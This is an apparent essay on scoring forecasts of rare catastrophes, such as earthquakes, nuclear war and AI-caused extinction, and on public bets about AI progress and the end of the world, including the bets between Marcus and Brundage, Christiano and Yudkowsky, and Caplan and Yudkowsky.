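The expected Brier score depends on the absolute gap between the forecast and the true probability, so it can rank rare-event forecasts in ways that seem wrong. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%. A forecast of 0% is off by 10 points and one of 25% is off by 15, so 0% gets the better expected score, even though it rules out something that happens one time in ten and 25% only overstates the risk. The Brier score is still proper, and a forecast of 10% would beat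 both, but the problem arises when comparing forecasts that are all wrong.

The log score depends on the ratios between probabilities, which often fit the decision better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of an imminent major hurricane. A 0.1% chance may not be worth preparing for, while a 1% chance could justify significant preparations and a 10% chance a mandatory evacuation. The first two forecasts would receive almost the same Brier score.

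However, switching to the log score doesn't make survival more informative. The 0.04-bit difference in the table is the base-2 logarithm of the 1.03-to-1 ratio, and no scoring rule can get more evidence from survival than that ratio provides. The log score separates the two forecasts clearly only if the catastrophe happens.

Both scores favor the true probability on average, but it can take many forecasts for that advantage to show. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) tested several proper scoring rules on a different kind of forecast, one that covers many quantities at once. With realistic amounts of data, the rules often failed to distinguish a seriously flawed forecast from the correct one.

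### Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have much more data on rare events than extinction researchers do. They divide a region into thousands of small cells and estimate the probability of an earthquake in each. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines how well scores work for such forecasts.

In one case, they assumed 10,000 cells and compared a forecast of 0.1% per cell with a forecast one-third as large. They declared a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

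| True chance per cell | Score | No winner | Correct winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% |
| 0.1% | Log | 70% | 30% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 85% | 15% |
| 0.033% | Log | 85% | 15% |

The scores almost never favored the wrong forecast, but they usually favored neither. The higher forecast implies about ten earthquakes and the lower about three. The Brier score favored the higher forecast only if at least 13 earthquakes occurred, and the log score only if at least 12 did. Both scores favored the lower forecast only if one or none occurred.

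This test is stricter than the comparison of Dana and Omar. If ten cells had earthquakes, the likelihood ratio would be about 75 to 1 in favor of the higher forecast, but neither forecast would win under this test. Using the likelihood ratio means assuming that one of the two forecasts is exactly right, while Serafini and colleagues allowed for both being wrong. Their approach is more realistic for extinction, so the figure of 331 questions is probably optimistic.

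They also found a fault in a score that seismologists had used, which rates each forecast relative to the others. In the case above, with a true chance of 0.1%, they considered two forecasts, each scored against a reference forecast that was five times too high. The score favored the forecast that was too low 33% of the time and almost never favored the correct one. This is because nearly every cell has no earthquake, and in each of those cells the lowest forecast scores slightly better. A contest that scored people this way on rare disasters could reward them for dismissing the risk.

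Serafini and colleagues recommend checking, before any results come in, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish between the forecasts. Two estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 fail this check.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the press attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it. But a forecaster who is judged only after disasters does best by always predicting disaster.

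A hypothetical country has two financial crashes in 20 years. Every year, one economist puts the chance of a crash at 90% and another puts it at 10%. In the two crash years, the first economist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second has 0.81. Over all 20 years, the first averages 0.73 and the second 0.09.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible prediction of a quantity, and an "extremist" used the same information but always added 2.5. Over 10,000 cases, the average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. In the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

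The dilemma can have serious consequences for forecasters. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. According to Serafini and colleagues, the estimated chance of a large earthquake nearby was on the order of 0.1% in the days before it struck. An earthquake after a forecast of 0.1% is some evidence that the forecast was too low, but to judge it fairly, we would also have to count all the times seismologists said 0.1% and no large earthquake followed.

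Lerch and colleagues therefore recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, a critic could collect every forecast in which an economist gave a crash at least a 50% chance and count how many were followed by a crash. Proper scoring rules can also give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding false alarms.

Extinction forecasts have the opposite bias, because only survivors can grade them. The grades will always favor whoever gave the lowest probability, and a forecast of 0% will get a perfect score.

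### Tetlock's exchange with Taleb

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, has long argued that the worst events matter more than all the ordinary ones combined. In 2022 he and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. On this view, predicting next year's temperature 10% more accurately is worth little if the forecaster overlooks a 0.01% chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

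Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were always meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to assess extreme risks. The methods worked for that purpose. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and the official control group. But they conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the methods' benefit to judgment to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events".

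The illustrative curves in their reply, which they based on tournament results, help show why. On these curves, superforecasters who catch half of the events that happen also raise false alarms for 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Suppose 300 of 1,000 possible events happen. The superforecasters would catch 150 and raise 112 false alarms, so most of their alarms would be right. If only one in 1,000 happened, they would raise about 320 false alarms for every event they caught. Ordinary forecasters would raise about 620, so the superforecasters would still be better, but neither group's alarms would be much use on their own.

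Tetlock and colleagues did not accept that forecasting rare events is hopeless. Nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters could produce teams that cope with extreme risks, and they said neither side knew the limits of those methods. They also argued that short-run forecasts can give early warning. If a US president had raised his estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% in the fall of 2019, he might have acted differently, especially if the people briefing him had good forecasting records. But pandemics are easier to forecast than extinction from AI because they have happened many times before.

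Their strongest argument is that decisions about precaution also rely on implicit numbers. Society cannot prepare fully for every disaster someone can imagine, and if a frightening story were enough to justify precaution, people could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Governments therefore need estimates of rare risks, but that doesn't mean anyone can make accurate ones.

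### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock asked some long-range questions in 1988 and 1997 as part of his study of expert political judgment. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers of 13 forecasters from 1988 and 34 from 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

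| Topic | Share that changed within 25 years | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

When the nuclear experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. They also beat a rule that always predicted no change over 10 and 25 years. Experts on borders had no advantage over other forecasters. The study is therefore evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead, but that this ability depends on the subject.

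The study by Tetlock and colleagues contains very little information about small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything nearer to 0% than 10% down to zero, so 65% of their answers were zero. A zero could have meant 4% or one in a billion. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they warn that the sample was small.

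The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the experts had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

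Those 25 years without nuclear war are also limited evidence that the risk was low. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022. The outcome is therefore less than four times as likely under a risk near zero as under a risk of 5% a year.

### Why the skill may not transfer

Tournament forecasters get quick feedback. A forecaster who overestimates how often governments fall will see several survive within a year and can adjust, but nobody gets such feedback on an estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100.

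Tournament forecasters can also start from base rates, such as how often similar leaders have lost office. This method doesn't work well when the record contains no cases. In 1997 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat for 52 years. Using the frequency over those years as the yearly risk gives a 0% chance of nuclear use in the next 25 years. Treating every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, as Open Philanthropy's dashboard does for its success rates, gives 32%. The estimate therefore depends largely on the starting assumption, and a good record on questions with many past cases doesn't show which assumption is better.

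*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests giving more weight to very low probabilities when combining forecasts, because a calibrated forecaster must have good evidence to go far below everyone else. This reasoning supports trusting low estimates only if the forecaster is calibrated at very low probabilities, which is in doubt for extinction.

The 2022 tournament allows a partial test of whether forecasters' short-run accuracy can inform judgments about extinction risk. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were therefore on both sides of the dispute over how large the long-run risks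 are.

A lack of correlation doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because 38 questions may be too few to identify the best forecasters. Superforecasters and experts had almost identical accuracy, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast that nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Forecasting no change can work well on such questions but requires no knowledge of nuclear weapons or AI, and it would work equally well on extinction until extinction happened.

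### Pooling unlikely events

Some checks on low estimates are still possible. An obvious one is to collect many unrelated forecasts of about 1% and see whether about 1% of the events happened. This would be practical at Metaculus. Hickman (2024), who worked there, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy.

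Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events, such as a particular bank failing this year, a certain volcano erupting, or a named minister resigning this week. If the estimates are accurate, about ten of the events should happen, give or take three. If only one happens, the forecaster has probably been exaggerating small risks. If the true chance is 1%, it takes about 960 questions on average for the results to favor 1% over 2% by 20 to 1.

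The events also have to be independent, because a single financial crisis could cause dozens of bank failures and make a good forecaster look terrible. More importantly, a forecaster can be right about the group of questions as a whole and badly wrong about one of them. Suppose extinction is one of the 1,000 questions, and its true chance is 10% instead of 1%. The expected number of events rises from 10 to 10.09, which is too small a change to detect.

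Pooling is therefore better for discrediting forecasters than for validating them. If events that someone gives a 1% chance happen only one time in 1,000, there is good reason to doubt their 3% estimate for extinction. If those events happen 1% of the time, we learn only that the person estimates small probabilities well when they have evidence to work from.

### Checking the components

An estimate of extinction usually depends on several steps, some of which people can observe. Suppose two forecasters break down their estimates as follows.

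| Step | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses humans at nearly everything by 2100 | 60% | 40% |
| If so, it escapes human control | 20% | 5% |
| If so, it kills everyone | 25% | 19% |
| **Chance of extinction** | **3%** | **0.38%** |

If AI reaches the first step in 2035, the first forecaster's estimate should rise to 5% and the second's to 0.95%. The first forecaster was somewhat closer on the pace of AI, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of five because most of the disagreement was about control, which the first step doesn't test.

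The tournament has already produced evidence of this kind. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which favors the experts' forecast by almost four to one. On three other AI benchmarks, the experts assigned two to three and a half times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because the same general progress in AI drove all of them. If they were, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, and even a small part of that ratio is far more evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would provide.

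These results are a good reason to doubt any low estimate that relied on slow AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust the experts' estimates of extinction risk. The experts may simply expect faster change in general, and expecting faster change made them less accurate than superforecasters on clean energy. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

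The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes its finding that the participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. We can't use the outcomes of the indicators they agreed on to decide which group to believe.

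### Catching incoherent numbers

Consistency checks, which don't require knowing the outcome, also work on risks that build up over time. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. People who mistakenly add the yearly risks get 100%, and those who mistakenly average them get 1%.

In 1997, experts put the risk of nuclear war at 5% over ten years. At a constant yearly risk, that implies 12% over 25 years and 40% over a century, and they gave 11% and 40%. Non-experts put the ten-year risk at 13%, which implies 29% and 75%, but they gave only 18% and 42%. Group averages needn't follow this formula exactly, and someone might reasonably expect the risk to fall over time. Still, Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear experts forecast proliferation more accurately and also came closest to the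 formula in those forecasts, so coherence may be a sign of skill. It doesn't settle the risk over a century, since the two groups' estimates of that differed by only two points.

Another test is to ask the same question in two ways. In a public survey alongside the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A commenter on the announcement asked whether an AI expert who says 2% might have said 1 in 50,000 on a different form. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it. If someone's answer does change that much with the format, a good record on other questions can't support their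 estimate, because they have no stable estimate.

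## Public bets on AI progress between AI-risk researchers and skeptics

People can check the pace of AI progress sooner than any other part of an extinction estimate, so researchers who expect very capable AI within years have bet on it with skeptics. An earlier dispute about catastrophe also led to a famous bet.

### A bet on metal prices

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and expected a growing population to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find more of them or use substitutes, and in 1980 he bet against Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's colleagues. Ehrlich's side chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the bundle cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would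 pay it if the bundle cost less. All five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The bet began near the end of a commodity boom, and metal prices swing so widely that a single decade was weak evidence about long-run scarcity.

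Metal prices were also a poor measure of what Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about, since metals can become expensive without anyone going hungry. In 1995 Simon offered to bet on measures of human welfare. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 trends instead, including global temperature and cropland per person. Simon declined because these did not measure welfare directly. Like the metals bet, bets on AI have depended too much on the dates chosen and have measured too little of what the two sides disagree about.

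### How odds bound a belief

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. Two months later, the two published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by then. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

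Let p be the probability that AI manages eight tasks. Brundage breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

> 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), so p = 20,000/22,000 ≈ 91%.

Taking the bet suggests that Brundage put his chance of winning above 91% and that Marcus put it below. This is a strong claim for Brundage to make, since he would have to be about 89% sure of each task if the tasks were independent and equally likely. The bet reveals almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs, because he would have had reason to accept whether he put Brundage's chance at 85% or 1%, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance in early 2025. At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average.

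Both men also pledged to donate their own amount whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400. His break-even probability is still 91%, because both amounts are a fifth of the sums pledged, but he has less reason to be careful. If both men would choose the same charity, the result affects only their reputations.

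### The ten tasks in late 2026

A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has built the system, so the lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that a task doesn't count.

Marcus was ahead at the end of 2025. He had forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by then, and Taylor judged this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, though AI could perhaps pass the reading test. On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. This was before the autumn's results in mathematics, which bear on two of the tasks.

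One task is for AI to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. A suggested amendment would test AI on 20 papers from different areas and require success on all 20. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the proof. AI that can do this can probably formalize most ordinary papers, but formalizing only 19 of the 20 would fail the suggested test.

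The other task is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AI could not have found it without months of guidance from Alpöge. A similar dispute over credit followed OpenAI's September proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to such results because, they argue, a real proof must give people understanding. The judges will have to decide how much human involvement counts as "little" and whether mathematics counts as science.

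Two more tasks require AI to write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, again with little or no human help. The closest evidence comes from Ajeya Cotra's August check of her forecasts, *Hurtling through 2026*. Both AI models she consulted answered that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired existing game. These two tasks and the discovery task could decide the bet, because Brundage loses if AI fails all three, even if it passes the other seven.

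The remaining tasks include following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing obituaries, legal briefs and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. AI already does most of these in some form, so the dispute is about reliability. The terms rule out invented cases in the briefs. If a brief has 40 citations and each has a 99% chance of being real, about a third of such briefs will contain at least one fake. The verdict on a model could therefore depend on whether the judge wants one impressive brief or 20 flawless ones.

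### The unanswered challenge to Elon Musk

Four of the ten tasks come from an earlier challenge. In May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against this, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five tasks. Four were about films, novels, code and proofs, and the fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur, matched the stake and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not reply, and he has not answered Marcus's offers to bet $1 million on each of two later forecasts.

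Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said. But $500,000 is trivial to Musk, and accepting would have given a critic publicity, so he had reason to ignore the offer whatever he believed. He may even have passed up a good bet, since in early 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. The same forecasters thought Brundage would probably lose, so the odds depend heavily on the number of tasks and the deadline. Because Musk didn't respond, he never had to agree on a definition. In April 2024 he had forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. When that forecast came due, Taylor could only call it "mostly false", because AI was far better at some things than others.

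### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

Some bets about the speed of AI progress are between people who agree that AI is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will cause human extinction, expects its abilities to jump abruptly. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects them to rise more smoothly. In November 2021 they looked for a forecast they disagreed on and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six problems for high school students. They staked credibility instead of money.

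Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025, and a less than 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. Christiano had raised his figure after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, because some years have several problems that suit a machine and AI would get four tries.

Taking the two figures as exactly 8% and 16%, the log score gives:

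> Gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
>
> No gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Yudkowsky stood to gain almost eight times as much as Christiano because he gave the less likely outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano suggested that he state a higher probability if he wanted more credit. At 40%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2.3 bits if there was a gold medal and lost 0.6 bits if there wasn't.

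One bit of evidence means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had studied the question closely, and suggested increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable. The calculation uses only the probability each man gave, so it overstates what one hurried forecast shows about his judgment.

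The two men had also never agreed on a single wording. Christiano's forecast required an AI built before the contest, which takes place in July, while Yudkowsky's required the technical capability to exist "by end of 2025". An AI finished in October 2025 that could have won gold in July would have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. One reader doubted that the announcement met the bet's standards yet, while another thought it clearly met Yudkowsky's wording. Christiano then confirmed the outcome, and a play-money market on the forecast resolved Yes. The gap between the two deadlines did not affect the outcome, because the models had succeeded at the July contest itself.

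Yudkowsky had earned his bit, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of new ability. The coach of the US team rates Olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems that AI solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". AI had already solved a 30 at that year's US Olympiad and a 40 at the 2024 international contest. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Epoch AI did find the models' reliability impressive, since they had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

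The models might well have missed gold on a typical exam, and Christiano would then have scored slightly better than Yudkowsky even though the AI was the same. Simon had the same kind of luck with his decade. Christiano's other forecast held up, but only because of its time limits. Google's AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the 2024 contest but took up to three days, while contestants get a few hours.

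### Skeptics who conceded early

In April 2022 a widely read post gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They named seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a set date.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
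|---|---|
| Above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | Random guessing already scores 25%, and the trend was steep |
| A training run on a billion-dollar scale | The trend pointed to it within a few years |
| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems need little insight |
| Above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding test | Incorrect programs could pass |
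| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes | Still a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive farther than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 that at least two of the milestones would be met by January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 that the same would happen by 2030. He needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average, while Barnett and Besiroglu needed only 25%. Barnett said he expected to lose this second bet but thought it was still worth taking at those odds.

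Commenters pointed out that these terms did not contradict the original post. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance may give two benchmark results a higher chance, but not necessarily one as high as 75%. The small number of people who accepted the bet was therefore poor evidence that few believed the warning.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, well before either deadline. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if AI unexpectedly stalled. Two milestones were later met before the earlier deadline, which supported the decision to concede. OpenAI's o1 model passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and the Olympiad gold came in July 2025.

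Barnett's main lesson was that he had chosen milestones by their reputation. He had relied on descriptions of the MATH dataset as very difficult and opened it only after a Google model did well on it in 2022. He then found that the earlier record of 6.9% had come from a small, outdated model, which made the rapid improvement less surprising. He did change his views on AI, but he blamed much of the loss on a poor choice of tests.

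Besiroglu later took the other side of a bet and won. In March 2025 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI would autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave him 3-to-1 odds, so Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Litt was also the judge. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes a statement in which Litt said he now expected to lose. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he had conceded by August, more than three years early and before the Riemann proof.

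The economist Bryan Caplan has been slower to concede. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, he bet Barnett in *AI Bet!* that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan grades the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist. Each side staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. It is unclear from the terms whether Caplan, if he loses, would owe Barnett $500 on top of returning that payment or would only return it.

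Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, gave it 73 out of 100, enough for the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B three years later. He had argued that new technologies overpromise at least 95% of the time, and now wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. But he kept the bet open because inflation was reducing what he would owe and he gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, also gave the exam an A but wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. Caplan had changed his mind within months, so an unresolved bet isn't a reliable guide to what the bettors currently think.

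### Bets on economic growth

Exams and benchmarks don't show whether AI will change much outside the test. Two newer bets use economic output instead. Caplan made one with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and gives its terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. The other is between William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's long-term future, and the economist Benjamin Moll. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives its terms.

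| | Karnofsky against Caplan | MacAskill against Moll |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | World output in some year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | US output per person is at least 15% above its peak up to a year earlier |
| Deadline | End of 2044 | End of 2033 |
| Stakes | $1,000 against $5,000 | $10,000 against $40,000 |
| Break-even probability | 17% | 20% |
| Who decides | Caplan | Official statistics, with an arbiter for disputes |

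World output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At a more usual 3%, it would grow 1.8-fold. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period. He expects AI to transform the economy but is undecided about whether the result will be good or bad, so he wins in both cases. The bet therefore tests whether something extreme happens, whatever the cause. For example, he would win if a nuclear war halved world output.

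Caplan has promised to count output that official figures miss, such as goods that uncontrolled AI systems make in space for their own purposes. MacAskill and Moll chose a published statistic, which is easier to check but needed extra clauses. If output fell by 15% in a slump and recovered fully within a year, it would have grown by almost 18% without any help from AI, so one clause measures growth from the previous peak. Another excludes AI systems from the population count. Two others joined MacAskill's side with $25,000 each, both against Andrew Ho, who risks $200,000. Nobody has put money in escrow, so all of them are trusting one another to pay.

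The break-even probabilities in these bets assume that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins, which is doubtful if AI makes everyone rich. If a dollar were worth only half as much to MacAskill after explosive growth, his $40,000 in winnings would be worth $20,000 to him, and his break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. He partly avoids the problem by having any winnings go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, though that money might also arrive too late to help much.

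### Speed and danger

These bets are all about how fast AI improves or how much it changes the economy, neither of which determines how dangerous it is. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan accepts that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but still scoffs at the idea that it will cause extinction. Marcus, who bets against rapid progress, worries about what would happen if progress outran work on aligning AI with human values. Brundage bets on rapid progress but thinks there should be brakes on it.

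People can also agree that a milestone has been reached and draw opposite conclusions from it. Marcus did not see the Riemann proof as a sign that general intelligence had arrived, because a talented mathematician had to steer the work. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He thinks the same methods could make AI very good at anything testable, including improving AI. A bet on the date of the proof would have had a clear winner but would not have settled that disagreement.

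As with the 2022 tournament's forecasts about the Olympiad, losing a bet against fast AI progress counts against a low estimate of danger only if that estimate relied on slow progress. By the time Barnett conceded his 2022 bet, he had moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. But he still expected a long gap between impressive software and that transformation, because regulation, war or other events might delay it.

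Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet closer to their disagreement about the danger of AI. Christiano offered a bet that put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky expected the world to end before such a bet could pay him. They found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time and on which Yudkowsky held the extreme view. Because of this difficulty, some people have bet directly on the end of the world, with the pessimist paid up front.

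## Bets on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct. A prepaid bet gets around this by having the optimist pay first. The pessimist can spend the money before the expected disaster and has to repay it, with interest, only if the world survives to an agreed date.

### The terms between Caplan and Yudkowsky

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known prepaid bet in early 2017. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

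Yudkowsky cares most about what he calls the cosmic endowment, the resources of the universe that humanity could one day use. Under the bet, the world has ended if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface and AI outside human control is diverting most of those resources to things of little human value. A third party whom both men accept would decide ambiguous cases, mainly by looking at what was happening to the resources. But if any biological humans are still on the surface, Caplan wins outright and is owed $200, even if AI has killed 99.9% of humanity.

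Under the bet's terms, Caplan wins if someone who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world in a specific way, but not if someone builds an AI and turns it loose. The distinction could matter only if some people survived away from the Earth's surface, because otherwise Caplan couldn't collect in either case. He writes that he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

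Several other clauses cover possible complications. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side of the bet, though Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 worth from him. If the official price index becomes unreliable, the two men will agree on another one or ask a third party. The world counts as not having ended if everyone still seems to be walking around, even if someone argues that we live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us.

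Caplan finds Yudkowsky's worry fanciful and wanted to narrow the gap between their views. Yudkowsky was impressed that Caplan had never lost a public bet and joked that he was exploiting this record to save the world. He required Caplan's announcement to mention it.

### The break-even probability

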